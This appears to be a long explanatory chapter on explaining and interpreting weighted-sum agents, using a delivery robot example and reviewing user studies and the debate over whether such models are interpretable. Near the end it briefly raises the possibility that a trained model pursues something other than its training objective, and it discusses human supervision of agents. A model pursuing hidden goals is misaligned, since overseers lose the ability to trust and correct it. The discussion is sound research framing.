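An explanation can get every number right and still give someone a false idea of why the robot acted. Near ties are a common cause. Suppose the footpath's speed score is 0.39 instead of 0.5. The footpath still beats waiting, by 0.05 points, and the explanation is still that it is faster. At 0.37 the robot waits, and the explanation becomes that waiting is safer and saves battery. A difference of 0.02 in one score, which could easily be a measurement error, has changed the whole explanation. The program should therefore report the winning option's lead along with the reasons, and flag when that lead is smaller than the likely error in the scores.

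If the robot chose at random, with odds proportional to its totals, it would sometimes take the road. The road's advantages could not outweigh its disadvantages, because it scores 2.0 higher than the footpath on speed and 4.2 lower on everything else combined. A program that printed the largest advantage would wrongly give speed as the reason for the choice. The true explanation is that the road had a 29% chance and the draw selected it, so the robot has to log the odds and the draw.

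Charts that show only one action's contributions cause a different mistake. Safety favours waiting, which gets 8.0 points for it, over the footpath, which gets 7.2. But those 7.2 points are most of the footpath's 10.9, so a reader who saw only the footpath's chart would probably conclude that the robot took it for safety's sake. In an extreme case, a factor for whether the parcel is locked in, with a weight of 20 and a score of 1 for every action, would supply nearly two thirds of the footpath's total and have no effect on the decision. Subtracting one action's contributions from another's removes such a factor.

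The differences between two options still depend on how the designer divides up the factors. If the footpath's safety advantage over the road were split into four factors (cars, bicycles, pedestrians and kerbs) worth 1.0 each, speed would become the largest single difference, at −2.0. The explanation would need three advantages instead of one, though the robot would behave as before. Klein arranged factors in a tree partly for this reason, as did Carenini and Moore, so that a program can compare safety as a whole and give the details to anyone who asks.

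Hard limits cause the worst errors, because they apply before the robot adds anything up. Suppose the company forbids any route with a safety score below 0.5, which rules out the road. Someone asks why the robot didn't take the road, and the program replies that the footpath's greater safety outweighs its slower speed. The sum is correct, but it played no part in rejecting the road. The what-if answer is also false, since the robot would not take the road even with a speed weight of 20. Klein planned for this case in 1987. Questions about ineligible options would go to a separate routine, which would list the conditions those options had failed. The robot needs a record of the routes it excluded and the limit each one broke, and it should also be able to report when a route was never on its list.

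## Testing whether people understand the agent

An explanation can avoid all of these errors and still not help its reader. To find out whether it helps, the delivery company has to test the dispatchers who supervise the robot. It can test whether they can predict what the robot will do, describe how it chooses, and notice when it is wrong.

A person can pass one of these tests and fail another. A dispatcher could predict every choice from the weights and scores without noticing that a camera error made a busy road look empty. Another might explain correctly that the robot gives up speed for safety, but guess wrong about a particular street because they can't tell how the robot will score it.

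### A price model with its weights shown or hidden

The largest of these experiments used a weighted sum that predicts prices. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments and asked them to estimate, with help from a linear model, what flats in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. One version of the model used two factors, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The other used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some people saw the weights, while others saw only the model's prediction.

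Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, and the two models gave the same rounded price for every ordinary flat. So any differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 people, including a group with no model. After ten practice flats, people with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what price the model would give, saw the price it gave, and then estimated what the flat had sold for. The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there were, so it valued a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom.

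People were best at guessing the price the model would predict when it used two factors and they could see the weights. People who saw eight weights did worse than everyone else, including those who saw none. The researchers had not planned the comparison between eight weights and none, but the next experiment gave the same result. Visible weights seem to help people predict a model only if there are few enough to use.

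Seeing the weights did not make people rely on the model more. People who could see the weights of a two-factor model moved about as far from its price as people using an eight-factor model with hidden weights. Both groups would have done better to accept the model's price on ordinary flats, where it was more accurate than they were. People reported slightly more confidence in the model with visible weights, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant in the second experiment.

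Most surprisingly, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom flat than people who could not. For the less unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price. People who saw the weights still ended up further from the true price, and the group with no model came closest.

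The second experiment, with 750 people, divided the prices by ten to bring them near the American median, and the main results were the same. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model, and then revised their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

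Someone who first says $800,000, sees a model price of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. People's weight of advice did not differ significantly between the open two-factor model and the hidden eight-factor model. Telling people that the hidden model's prices came from a human expert made no significant difference either. But this time people who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes as well as the others, perhaps because they had already thought about each flat themselves.

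The fourth experiment tested whether the weights had been distracting people from the flats. It had 800 people, used only the two-factor model, and included two odd flats with one bedroom and three bathrooms each, one measuring 726 square feet and the other 350. Half the people saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't see the message, people shown the weights again corrected the model less than people who weren't shown them. The message led people to correct the model more, and showing the weights then made no significant difference.

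Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had also suspected that people who could calculate the model's price were anchoring on their own accurate guess of it. That can't be the whole explanation, because nobody in the fourth experiment had to guess the model's price and the harm still appeared. The researchers could also warn people about every odd flat because they knew exactly which ones were odd. A real program that flags unusual cases will miss some, and people may look less carefully at a case that has no flag.

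### What carries over to an agent

The price model was a prediction aid that never chose an action, and a person always had the final say. To predict an agent's action, people only need to know which total is highest, so they can make some errors and still be right when one total is much higher than the others. But they also have more to calculate, because the delivery robot needs a sum for every action, while the price model needed only one for each flat.

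Any plain sum can make the model's mistake, because it adds up each factor without regard to the others. The value of a third bathroom depends on the number of bedrooms, and the value of a fast delivery depends on whether the soup is still in the bowl. A dispatcher who is busy checking the robot's arithmetic could miss the spilled soup. However, the participants were members of the public who had practised on ten flats, and a dispatcher who reads the same table every day may get better at noticing such things.

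The visible weights did help the researchers. They could see that the model gave a large weight to each extra bathroom, and they used this to construct a flat that it would misprice. They note that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. A list of weights may therefore be more useful to an engineer looking for faults than to a user handling one case after another.

### A game agent with its forecasts shown

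Anderson and colleagues tested how well people understood an agent that chose actions in a strategy game. On each turn, the agent had to choose one of four areas of the map and attack whatever was there. *Reward bars* showed its forecasts for the six named parts of its reward, with one bar per part for each action.

The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and none were computer science students or had taken a course in AI. The researchers divided them into four groups of about 30. Everyone saw the game and the agent's moves. One group saw nothing else, one also saw the reward bars, one also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the map that most affected the forecasts, and one saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move, then saw the move and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent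 made its decisions.

The researchers gave each description 25% for each of four basic ideas it included, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score. They added small amounts for finer points and deducted marks for errors. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

| Comparison | Better descriptions | Probability by chance |
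|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | Both | 0.005 |
| Reward bars against no reward bars | Reward bars | 0.012 |
| Saliency maps against no saliency maps | Saliency maps | 0.086 |

Reward bars and saliency maps helped people notice different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen the reward bars. Of the 15 who wrote that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the saliency maps.

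Only eight people mentioned the agent's "paranoia", its exaggerated forecasts of friendly losses, and all eight had seen the reward bars. If the bars had made no difference, the probability that all eight would come from the half of the participants who saw them would be about 1 in 256. The bars made it possible to find the fault, but about 50 other people who saw them did not mention it.

The predictions gave a much less tidy result. With four areas to choose from, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

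| Decision | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of people with no explanation were right |
| 4 | 77% of all participants were wrong, and most of those who were right had seen the reward bars |
| 6, 9 and 11 | People with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best |
| 10 and 12 | No group did better than guessing |

At decision 6, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. People with no explanation could get this right with a simple rule, while some people with both explanations tried to use everything they had seen. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At decision 10, everyone who had seen only the reward bars was wrong. The agent's own health mattered there, and the bars did not show it.

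No group got better at predicting the agent's moves over the 14 decisions. The group with both explanations wrote better descriptions than the group with neither, but was worse at predicting some of the moves. A researcher might have concluded that nobody needed an explanation if the study had used only decisions 2, 3, 5 and 13, or that explanations do harm if it had used only decisions 6, 9 and 11.

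### Reading an agent's priorities

In later studies of reward bars, participants had an easier task. They had to judge which of two parts of the reward had more influence on the agent's choices. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested 127 people on simulated drivers and 159 others on agents that play Pac-Man. They trained the agents with different priorities. The "Good Citizen" driver, for example, earned 8 points for keeping to the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. People saw either short videos of an agent or still pictures with reward bars.

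The bars improved people's answers in both settings, but some priorities remained hard to identify. One driver earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw the bars got its priorities right 44% or 55% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the situations. People who saw videos were right 18% or 26% of the time. For a Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills, the best group was right only 31% of the time. People could answer ghosts, pills or "no preference", so guessing would have been right about as often.

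Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suits reward bars very well. The bars show how much of each reward the agent expects, so people can nearly read the answer off the chart. Participants did not have to predict a move or spot a mistake.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) tried combining the bars with short videos. Each video showed what happened after the driver's chosen action. A red rectangle moving away from the car showed where the car would have gone over the next seven steps if the driver had taken its second choice. The table gives the share of correct answers about the drivers' priorities.

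| What people saw | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of behaviour only | 0.31 | – |
| Outcome videos | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Reward bars and outcome videos | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In the second study, everyone used all three kinds of explanation and saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them with it. Practice can't explain the result of the first study, because each person saw only one kind. An outcome video may help because it shows what a forecast refers to. For example, a bar labelled "changing lanes" is easier to understand after people have watched the car change lanes.

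People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how well they worked. In the second study, 53% ranked the combination last, although they did best with it. In the first, people who saw only videos of behaviour scored lowest and gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, though the ratings did not differ significantly between groups. A company that asked its dispatchers which explanation they liked could easily choose one that works less well.

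### Measuring simulatability without people

Studies like these are slow and expensive. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose two substitutes that a computer can measure. The time a program takes to compute one action stands in for a person's effort to work it out, and the program's size in bytes stands in for the effort of reading the whole policy.

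For this to be fair, the programs must be in the same form, since one line of code can call a library that does thousands of calculations. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrite every policy as plain Python that does one operation after another. A linear policy for the Mountain Car task, for example, becomes three weighted sums of the car's position and speed, one for each action, and a few comparisons to find the largest. Without this step, policies of the same kind got almost the same score even when one had many more parameters than another.

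One study trained about 40,000 simple policies to imitate neural networks, and found that the ranking of policy types by simplicity depended on the measure. Decision trees ran faster than neural networks, because a tree uses only one path of branches for each decision. But a small neural network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The type of policy with the best balance of simplicity and performance also varied by task. It was a neural network in a lunar landing task and a tree in Pong.

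Kohler and colleagues checked their measures against earlier user studies, which found, for example, that people understand decision trees more easily than equations, but they did not test anyone themselves. The measures also don't reflect what the numbers mean. If a programmer renamed the delivery robot's "safety" factor "x2", the program would score better because it would be a few bytes smaller and run just as fast. The measures are more useful for comparing versions of one design, such as robots with 3 and 30 factors, than for deciding whether anyone understands either version.

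Two recent papers compare decision trees with two kinds of linear formula, all made from neural networks that play Ms. Pac-Man, but the human participants saw only the trees. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, tested 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, and Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, tested 50 people. Each person worked out the tree's action in four situations and rated how much they trusted the tree.

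The factors in the trees had no names, so a typical question gave values such as "Feature 12 = 15111.683". A person could follow the branches correctly without knowing anything about ghosts or pellets, just as a person can calculate the sensor formula without making sense of it. The questions printed in *ReShap* use the same factors and scale as the earlier paper's tree, so the two studies may not be independent.

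The computer comparisons in *ReShap* are not evidence against weighted sums. The method it calls linear regression did badly, but that method computes a single number and rounds it to the number of an action, so 6.76 means action 7. This treats the action numbers as if they measured an amount. Logistic regression is closer to a weighted-sum agent because it computes a separate sum for each action and takes the highest. In the lunar landing task it kept 99% of one network's score, compared with 82% for the tree, but in Ms. Pac-Man the tree did better. Qian and colleagues leave comparing the different forms in tests with human participants to future work.

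### A test plan

A designer who wants to know whether dispatchers understand the delivery robot has to test them. Suppose the company claims that dispatchers understand the robot if they can see its table of contributions. One group should see situations and what the robot did in each. A second group should see the same information and the table. Without the first group, the company can't tell what people learned from the table and what they would have learned anyway by watching the robot.

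If the company can recruit a third group, it could give them the table with the factors labelled A, B and C. If the third group does as well as the second, people are using the arithmetic and the names add little.

People should practice with explanations before they are tested. In the user study for *RACCER* (2023), which compared two methods of explaining agents, people saw ten situations with explanations for each agent and then predicted its action in ten new situations without explanations. A test of a weighted-sum agent should also hide the table of contributions, because anyone who can see it only has to add them up. Ten test cases are too few if the results vary as much from case to case as they did for Anderson and colleagues.

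| Test | Cases | What the dispatcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 24: 8 routine, 8 in which speed and safety conflict, 8 with unusual combinations | Picks the action that the robot will take |
| Description | A written answer and a few questions about trade-offs | Explains how the robot chooses, and says, for example, how much speed makes up for losing 0.1 of safety (0.16) |
| Catching mistakes | 16, with the robot wrong in 8 | Sees the robot's choice, with the table if their group has it, and accepts or rejects it |

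The designer should choose the prediction cases so that the robot takes each action about equally often. If it took the footpath in 18 of the 24 cases, someone who always answered "footpath" would score 75%. The people who score the descriptions should not know which group wrote them.

The mistakes should include wrong scores, such as a high safety score caused by glare, and cases where the scores are right but adding them up leads to a bad choice, such as delivering spilled soup because it will arrive quickly. They should appear unpredictably among the right choices. A dispatcher who rejected everything would catch every mistake, so the measure should be the share of wrong choices rejected minus the share of right choices rejected. Someone who rejects 70% of the wrong choices and 30% of the right ones scores 40 points, the same as someone who rejects 50% and 10%.

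The number of people depends on how small a difference the company wants to detect. For a good chance (80%) of detecting a real difference between two groups, a standard rule of thumb is

people per group ≈ 16 × (spread of scores / smallest difference that matters)²

where the spread is the standard deviation. If dispatchers' prediction scores have a spread of 20 percentage points and the company cares about a lead of 15, it needs 16 × (20/15)² ≈ 29 people per group. For a lead of 10 points it needs 64. Using only four cases, as in the Ms. Pac-Man studies, would roughly double the number of people needed, because each person's score would depend more on luck.

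Before the test, the company should write down what result would count against its claim. With 29 people per group, the measured lead could be off by about 10 points in either direction. If the group with the table leads by 2 points, the true lead is probably between −8 and 12, which rules out the 15 points the company hoped for. If it leads by 8 points, the range is −2 to 18, and the company would need to test more people before deciding. The company should also look at unusual streets separately, since a large lead on routine streets could hide a loss on the unusual ones.

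If the group with the table predicts better but catches fewer mistakes, the company can still say that the table helps people predict the robot, but it has evidence against using the table for supervision. Based on the experiments with flats, it could then try asking dispatchers for their own choice before they see the robot's, or flagging unusual situations. It would have to test these changes on new people, and leave some unusual cases unflagged to see whether dispatchers still notice them.

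## Judging the claim that such an agent is interpretable

Suppose the dispatchers do well on every test, and the delivery company starts to advertise the robot as interpretable. The results show only what people with this training can do when they look at this table. Researchers have argued for years about the broader claim that a system is interpretable, mostly without testing users, and they don't all mean the same thing by the term.

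### The calculation as its own explanation

Rudin argues that an interpretable model's calculation is also its explanation, so the explanation can't be unfaithful. As an example of a model that needs a separate explanation, Rudin and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race in ways that age and criminal history didn't account for. Rudin and colleagues call this faulty logic, because a variable can matter to an approximation without mattering to the original. Outsiders couldn't settle the question by reading the COMPAS formula, because it is secret.

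COMPAS can also require more than 130 inputs, and typing errors in them have affected outcomes. Suppose a clerk enters the footpath's safety score as 0.09 instead of 0.9. The footpath's total falls from 10.9 to 4.4, so the robot waits. Anyone who looks at the table of contributions will see that safety gave the footpath only 0.7 points and can correct the entry, whereas if the formula were secret, they would see only that the robot waited.

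Rudin and colleagues hold that a readable model should let people decide whether to trust it, even if they end up trusting it less. A dispatcher who learns that the safety score began as a designer's guess may trust the robot less, and the model would still have served this purpose.

Their definition of an interpretable model is deliberately loose. It is a model that obeys constraints which make it easier for people to understand, and the constraints depend on the field. In training, this means minimising

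average error + C × interpretability penalty

where C sets how much accuracy the designer would give up for a more readable model. For a table of named quantities, the penalty might count the factors. For photographs that would be pointless, since a model that used only five pixels would be no easier to understand.

Rudin and colleagues also distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation people can understand, from partially interpretable ones. Their standard example of a fully interpretable model is a sum of a few factors, but they have in mind data in which every input is already meaningful. The delivery robot is fully interpretable if its safety score comes from a log of near misses. If a neural network computes the score from a camera image, most of the calculation happens in the network, where people can't readily follow it, and the robot is only partially interpretable.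 Their example of a machine that needs to be interpretable is a self-driving car that crashes because its vision system fails. If that car chose its actions by a weighted sum, investigators could see that the safety score was 0.9 but not why the vision system produced that score.

### Guarantees that cover every situation

Supporters of explicit sums can make a stronger claim, that such an agent is *mechanistically transparent*, meaning that people understand its internal structure well enough to know how it will behave on any input, even one nobody has tried. A short sorting program has this property, and so does an agent that maximises a simple formula people understand. A student who shows their working in an exam lacks it, because the working explains one answer but not how the student would handle the next question. The property is most valuable before a company deploys an agent, when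 nobody knows what situations it will meet.

The robot's weights allow some guarantees of this kind. Because the weight on safety is positive, raising an action's safety score never makes the robot drop that action. Because speed and battery together can make a difference of at most 7 points, the robot will never take an action whose safety score is more than 7/8 = 0.875 below that of another available action. We can prove both guarantees without running the robot, and they also hold for streets that haven't been built yet. Few people could prove anything similar about a large neural network.

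But the guarantee covers the safety scores, which can differ from how safe the routes actually are. Suppose camera error can make each score wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. One route's score might then be 0.1 too low and the other's 0.1 too high, so the real difference would have to be more than 0.875 + 0.2 = 1.075 for the guarantee to apply. The scale only runs from 0 to 1, so the difference can never be that large. The proof is still valid for the weighted sum, but it is useless as a guarantee about the street.

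A mechanistic account can also be less helpful than an ordinary one. A chess player might explain moving a queen to the opponent's side of the board by saying they wanted to play more aggressively. Shannon's machine could report only that the move had the highest value, after the opponent's best reply, of all the moves it searched. A coach would learn more from the player's explanation, though an engineer would learn more from the machine's because it identifies the procedure to change, for instance by searching one move deeper.

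*Beyond the Black Box* (Hu, 2025) extends the idea to a whole cognitive architecture, a design for a general reasoning system, in which people can trace decisions back to a set of initial weights and audit them. Auditors of the delivery robot could check that the weights are 5, 8 and 2 and that the code uses them. They would notice if an engineer had quietly raised the weight on speed to 11, which is enough to send the robot down the road, but they would miss a safety score that rises with glare, because all the weights would be correct.

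*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* deals with that gap by limiting neural networks to narrow jobs, such as classifying what a camera sees. A program that reasons from explicit beliefs and goals makes the executive decisions, such as where a robot should go next. All of the system's information goes to a central part that makes the decisions and builds the explanations, because a component that worked separately would be hard to explain. In the delivery robot, the camera's 0.9 would appear in the same log as the sum, so an investigator could quickly trace the fault to the camera rather than the weights. The investigator would then have to study the network by other means.

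### Too many factors, or obscure ones

Lipton doubts that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks unless someone first specifies what "interpretable" means. A robot that weighs 400 factors needs 1,200 multiplications to compare three actions. A small neural network with three inputs and four internal units needs 3 × 4 + 4 = 16 multiplications for each action, or 48 for all three, plus a simple step at each unit such as replacing a negative number with 0. A person could work through the network's calculations in a few minutes but would need most of a day for the robot's. The network is therefore more simulatable, but it is less decomposable because its four internal units don't have names, as the 400 factors do.

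Reducing the number of factors can make each one more obscure. Lipton argues that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of neural networks, which can work from raw data. Suppose an engineer finds that the robot avoids more accidents if its safety score is the logarithm of vehicles per minute, divided by the width of the pavement and adjusted for the time of day. The sum is still short, but a dispatcher can no longer tell what a 0.1 increase in the score means. Lipton cites a comparison in which linear models could approach a neural network's performance only by giving up decomposability in this way.

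Rudin and colleagues, by contrast, find no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But they accept that very small models nearly always lose some accuracy, so the two positions are closer than they seem. For tables of meaningful quantities, they report that most methods predict about equally well, so a readable model loses little accuracy. For images and sound, they recommend neural networks with an interpretable design rather than weighted sums. Lipton's objection therefore applies to a company that insists on feeding camera images into a short linear formula, which Rudin and colleagues wouldn't advise.

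When people can read an agent's factors, they also know what to manipulate. Lipton gives the example of FICO, the American credit score, whose makers chose a linear type of model partly because it is interpretable. Borrowers can improve their scores by regularly asking for higher credit limits, although this makes them no more able to repay a loan. Similarly, a café owner who wanted the delivery robot off the footpath and knew its formula could put out enough chairs to push its speed score below 0.38. Publishing the formula may still be right, but a designer should expect people to exploit it.

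Lipton advises anyone who claims a model is interpretable to choose a definition and show that the model meets it. For example, the delivery company could test the claim that a dispatcher can recompute any choice from the scores in two minutes, and might find it false.

### Replacing the labels

A more radical objection applies even to a short sum with plain names. The LessWrong forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) starts from a small diagram of causes. The season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which makes the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The words make the diagram look easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them. With different words, the same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects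 the next day's work. Replacing the words with random strings would leave the model unchanged but make it look much less interpretable.

Here is the delivery robot's table after the same treatment:

| Action | kv (weight 5) | qd (weight 8) | mz (weight 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 8.7 |
| A2 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 10.9 |
| A3 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 10.3 |

Replacing the labels leaves the agent simulatable. A reader can still work out that the robot takes A2, that a loss of 0.1 in qd cancels a gain of 0.16 in kv, and that the robot would switch to A3 if the weight on kv fell below 3.5. The guarantee about differences of more than 0.875 also still holds, as a fact about qd. But everything that decomposability added is gone, because the reader can't tell whether a gain of 0.16 in kv should make up for a loss of 0.1 in qd, or whether A2's score of 0.9 on qd is plausible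 for the street outside.

Wentworth accepts that connecting names to the world was never the model's job, but argues that this connection is exactly what interpretability is about. When researchers find a part of a neural network that responds reliably to trees, they count it as a success because they have learned what the part stands for. The equivalent test for a named model is to delete the names and try to work out the meanings again. Wentworth argues that people are no better at this for a box labelled "tree" than for a neuron, and that with an unlabelled network they can at least see that they don't know what the parts mean. A person who sees the word "sprinkler" may think they know what the number means.

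The robot only partly passes this test. An engineer could recover the meaning of mz by tracing it to a meter on the wheel motors. But if qd comes from a network that reads camera images, the engineer would have to vary the street and see how the number changes, which is also how researchers find out what a neuron represents. The label "safety" is only a hypothesis about what qd measures, and the engineer would still have to test it.

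### Replies to the label argument

Readers of the post objected that engineers make hand-built parts to fit their names. Someone chose a motor meter for the battery factor because it measures what the battery loses, so the name reflects a design decision. Wentworth replied by extending the argument to ordinary software. Variables in large programs do stop matching what they are supposed to represent, and many common bugs are of this kind. The near-miss counter that leaves out cyclists is an example, though an engineer can find that fault by reading the rule.

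The objection is also limited, because nobody knows how to write by hand a rule that recognises danger in a camera image as well as a trained network does. A fair comparison would be between a network and a structured model that also learned its parts from data, and those parts wouldn't have reliable names.

Another reply is that structure narrows what people have to inspect. The delivery robot's camera image can influence its choice only through one number per action, and that number can change the action's total by at most 8 points. An inspector who suspects that shopfronts affect the robot can look for the effect in those numbers. If a single network went straight from the image to the wheels, a shopfront could affect the steering in many different ways. If researchers discovered after years of study that such a network was computing a weighted sum of three quantities, they would regard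 this as a great advance, even if they couldn't yet say what the quantities were. The designer of a weighted-sum agent knows its structure from the start.

Wentworth conceded that a model made of separately designed pieces can be more interpretable than a network that does the same job, or as interpretable as a network that does a simpler one. But he maintained that the difference is one of degree, since in both cases the central problem is to find out how the numbers inside the model correspond to things outside it.

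The degree may be very large. Steven Byrnes, another writer on the forum, agreed with the main point but thought the title of Wentworth's post too strong. A model that needs five unlabelled numbers is easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, but if one needs a trillion and the other a quadrillion, nobody can interpret either, and it hardly matters which is smaller. If an engineer needs a day to find out what one unlabelled factor measures, 400 factors would take more than a year and a trillion would take 2.7 billion years.

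Correct labels wouldn't solve the problem at that size. Nathan Helm-Burger, whose comment appears in *All of Alex Khripin's Comments + Replies*, imagined turning a neural network into a diagram with a billion well-labelled parts. Helm-Burger thought the diagram would be somewhat easier to interpret than the network but would still overwhelm people, and wouldn't trust it with decisions that affect the fate of humanity. This is Lipton's point about the 400 factors on a much larger scale.

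### Disputes about the word

Some of the disagreement would disappear if people stopped using the word "interpretable". Khripin gives the example of a handwritten program that detects trees by looking for green pixels. It will miss bare trees in winter, and anyone who reads the program can predict this. Khripin therefore calls it interpretable, though not robust. Wentworth calls it "not interpretable", because anyone who interprets it as a tree detector will be wrong. The two agree about what the program computes and when it fails.

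The same disagreement could arise over a safety score that depends only on how many people are in view. Khripin could call the score interpretable because an engineer can see that an empty motorway will get the highest value, and Wentworth could disagree because the score doesn't measure safety. Renaming the factor "few pedestrians" would settle the disagreement without changing what the robot does.

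Replacing the word with a more specific claim shows what is still in dispute. These are four such claims about a delivery robot with a camera-based safety score:

| Claim | Status | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A person can recompute the choice from the scores | True | Do the arithmetic |
| The safety score follows real danger | Unknown until someone tests it | Compare it with near misses on the street |
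| An engineer can foresee when the score will be wrong | Doubtful for a trained network | Ask for predictions, then try those conditions |
| Another design could do the same job with far fewer unexplained numbers | Disputed | Build one and compare |

The last claim is empirical, and Wentworth's critics disagree about it. Byrnes thinks it plausible that structured models need fewer unlabelled numbers than neural networks, perhaps far fewer. A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that flexible probabilistic models will generally need about as many. On that view, a much smaller model is possible only when people understand a process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in some physics experiments, or when the data are too noisy to teach a larger model anything more.

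### Whether the difficulty comes from the world

If that reply is right, neural networks are hard to understand mostly because of the tasks people give them. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) defends this position in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* against people who want to replace networks with something more legible. The title refers to the huge blocks of numbers that make up a trained network. 1a3orn argues that any system able to predict human text as well as GPT-4, then a leading language model, would have to represent much of what people write about, so its contents would be hard to understand whatever form they took.

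1a3orn also thinks that general intelligence probably requires large numbers of simple connected units. Evolution has produced intelligence only in this way, and within a few years neural networks outperformed decades of hand-designed software for tasks such as translation, though 1a3orn admits that this isn't proof. Matrices may be the easiest such systems to study. Biological neurons fire at different times, and connection strengths stored in physical components might be hard even to read. The units of a digital network update in step, and researchers can copy, rerun and alter the network. For example, they have edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

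For some small tasks, a model's form does affect how easily people can understand it. Researchers found that a neural network trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, had learned to do it by combining waves. One line of ordinary code does the same job, and nearly everyone would find it easier to follow. But we can compare the two only because people already knew the rule. People also know the rule for choosing among three actions with given scores, so the delivery robot's sum is like the line of code. They don't know such a rule for judging from an image whether a child might step out from behind a parked van, so 1a3orn's argument applies to the network that does this.

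Byrnes illustrated the difficulty by asking whether a program's source code would contain facts such as "tires are usually black". If it does, the code will be enormous, because there are countless such facts and most have exceptions, such as muddy tyres. If it doesn't, the code must include a way to learn them. That code may be short and clear, but so was the code that trained GPT-3, an earlier language model that people call inscrutable. For the delivery robot, someone would have to type in facts such as which evenings people put their bins out and which junctions flood, or the robot would have to learn them.

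The exchange took place under Wyeth (2025), *Glass box learners want to be black box*, which examines the hope of making intelligence safe by writing a short, elegant program for it. Wyeth expects that such a program is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. One reason is a theorem by Shane Legg that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. Another is that once a program has removed every regularity, what remains is by definition incompressible, so it looks like random digits. Suppose the robot stores safety scores for 10,000 streets. If every street with a separate cycle lane gets 0.9 and every other street 0.4, one sentence and a list of cycle lanes can replace the table. The table can't be shortened this way if each street is dangerous for reasons of its own.

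Wyeth presents the essay as intuitive speculation with some mathematical support, and that support has gaps. Legg's theorem is about predictors that succeed on every sequence up to a given complexity, but a robot that serves one town doesn't need to succeed on all of them. An agent also doesn't have to compress what it knows as far as possible. The delivery company could keep all 10,000 scores in a table with a written reason beside each one. A person could check any row, though the table would take up more space than a compressed version and nobody could hold all of it in mind.

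Even a short program that stayed short might not be safe. Wyeth argues that safety depends on what an agent optimises, and that a simple algorithm doesn't necessarily make this easier to determine. Training a language model has a simple objective, to reduce its errors in predicting text, but the trained model may pursue something else. One reply to Wyeth's essay adds that simple systems can behave unpredictably, so people who understand a program's structure may still be surprised by what it does. Another grants that an elegant, well-understood design could rule out particular failures, but warns that a safe design has to rule out all of them.

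The delivery robot's weighted sum avoids Wyeth's problem because it doesn't learn, so the guarantees about its weights hold as long as nobody changes the weights. But the network that produces the safety score does learn, and each round of training can change what the score measures, even if its weight stays at 8.

### Legible values with an illegible world-model

One answer to Byrnes's question is to keep the agent's values legible and accept that people may not be able to follow how it forecasts the future. An agent needs a world-model, which represents how things are and what its actions would lead to, and values, which determine which of those results it prefers. A very capable agent would know many things that people don't, so its world-model could hardly be transparent to them, but its values might still fit on one page.

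A weighted-sum agent with learned scores is a small version of this design. The delivery robot's values are the weights 5, 8 and 2, and its world-model is whatever produces the scores. A large language model that chooses actions directly doesn't separate the two, because its knowledge and its way of deciding are mixed together in one network, and nobody can yet extract its values and read them. If the language model supplies only the scores and ordinary code computes the weighted sum, the values are separate again, at least for the last step.

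The objection is that an agent's values can only refer to things in terms of its world-model. A weight of 8 on safety applies to a number that the network produces, and the network may have no concept that matches what the designer cares about. If it learned in a town without trams, for example, it may have no concept of the danger of being hit by one. Or its concept may be slightly different, such as "few near misses that the robot noticed".

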